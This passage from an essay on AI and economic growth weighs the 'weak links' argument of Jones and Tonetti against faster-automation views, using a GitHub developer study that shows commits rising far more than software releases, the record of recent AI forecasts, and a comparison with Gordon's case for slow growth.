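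Slow automation of the last tasks may not prevent explosive growth. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that learn tasks from data. When machines eventually take over all tasks in this model, they take over the last ones very slowly, yet growth still explodes while wages stagnate.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts most of Jones's reasoning but disagrees about the speed. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs, and expects world growth of at least 30% by 2040. He thinks the weak links after that would mostly be things like energy, and the difficulty of replacing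 human labour would no longer matter.

Jones's examples suggest a slower timetable. Self-driving cars completed a desert race in 2005, and more than 20 years later they are still spreading. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans. These cases show that the last part of a job can take far longer to automate than the first. However, engineers built each of those systems for a single purpose, and the optimists' argument depends on machines that can learn many kinds of work. Robots that quickly learned unfamiliar physical jobs at an affordable price would be strong evidence for the faster timetable.

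### From writing code to releasing software

Software is a good place to look for weak links, because AI has changed programming more than almost any other work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same period could have included people using AI without the researchers knowing.

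The table adds up the effects of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of the work | Output with AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
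| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits increase by 180%, but releases increase by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, slightly below the value that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that Demirer blames the gap on ways of working that predate AI, and recommends smaller teams with more people on the later stages.

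The pattern is probably real, but the table exaggerates it. AI tends to write longer code than people do, so lines of code overstate how much useful work it does. Releases can also contain more than they used to, so a team that publishes monthly might double its new features without releasing more often. The 180% increase in commits includes agents that work alone, but the 30% increase in releases does not, because those agents could not publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145%, which is still nearly five times the increase in releases.

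The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps during their first three months did not increase in any of the four app stores that Demirer and colleagues studied. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. People also have limited time to use apps, which faster programming does not increase.

The bottlenecks could ease as the tools improve. Among early users of Claude Code, the tool's effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model in late 2025. The data are good evidence that bottlenecks exist, but they end in early 2026, before the best current models came out, so they don't show well how long the bottlenecks will last. If software releases start to catch up with commits, AI is probably taking over testing and reviewing as well.

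### Forecasts, and how earlier ones turned out

Economists' forecasts for the next decade differ widely but are all far from explosive. Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices, estimate 0.7 points. Cowen estimates that AI will add half a point to overall growth, because institutions, which are also a kind of weak link, change slowly. The growth experts in the older survey that Davidson cites expected little change from the past.

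Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI itself. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public was furthest off, along with superforecasters, who have an excellent record of prediction. AI experts were closer but still too cautious, and company leaders were the only group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of the year, but it reached 94% by September.

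This record is good reason to distrust forecasts that depend on AI improving slowly. It is weaker evidence against the weak-link argument, because Jones accepts that AI will keep improving quickly. AI can get much better at mathematics without adding nurses to a ward, and $100 billion is less than a tenth of a percent of world output. But the forecasters' mistakes do matter for the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti's historical data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents were very useful. If people have underestimated how soon AI will be able to do each task, they may also have underestimated how soon firms will hand those tasks over.

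### Weak links and Gordon's argument

Gordon and Jones both give reasons to expect American growth of roughly 2% or less for some time, but their reasons differ. Gordon doubts that AI is a great invention. Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but that the rest of the economy will hold back its effects. He also suggests that electricity, engines and computers may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could do the same for a while longer.

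Some of Gordon's reasoning is about weak links. He says that computers changed offices far more than construction, health care or education, and in 2025 his main doubt about AI was whether it could automate a large enough share of tasks. Both points would hold even if ideas were plentiful.

| What might happen | Effect on the claim that ideas are running out | Effect on the weak-link argument |
|---|---|---|
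| AI makes many valuable discoveries, but growth stays near 2% | Much weaker | Stronger |
| Machines take over care, building and teaching several times faster than they took over earlier work | Little direct effect | Much weaker |
| AI can do nearly every task, but new discoveries become rare | Stronger | Much weaker |

In the last case, growth could still be fast for a time, because firms could build more machines without any new ideas. The discoveries AI has made in mathematics this year count a little against the claim that ideas are running out, but hardly at all against the claim that weak links limit growth. The most useful evidence on weak links would be the share of tasks that still need people and the share of income that goes to computers. If the computers' share rose lastingly while computing kept getting cheaper, that would suggest that the tasks people do were no longer limiting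 what machines could produce. The present boom in data-centre construction is not enough to show this, because it reflects the income investors expect from computers rather than the income computers have generated so far.
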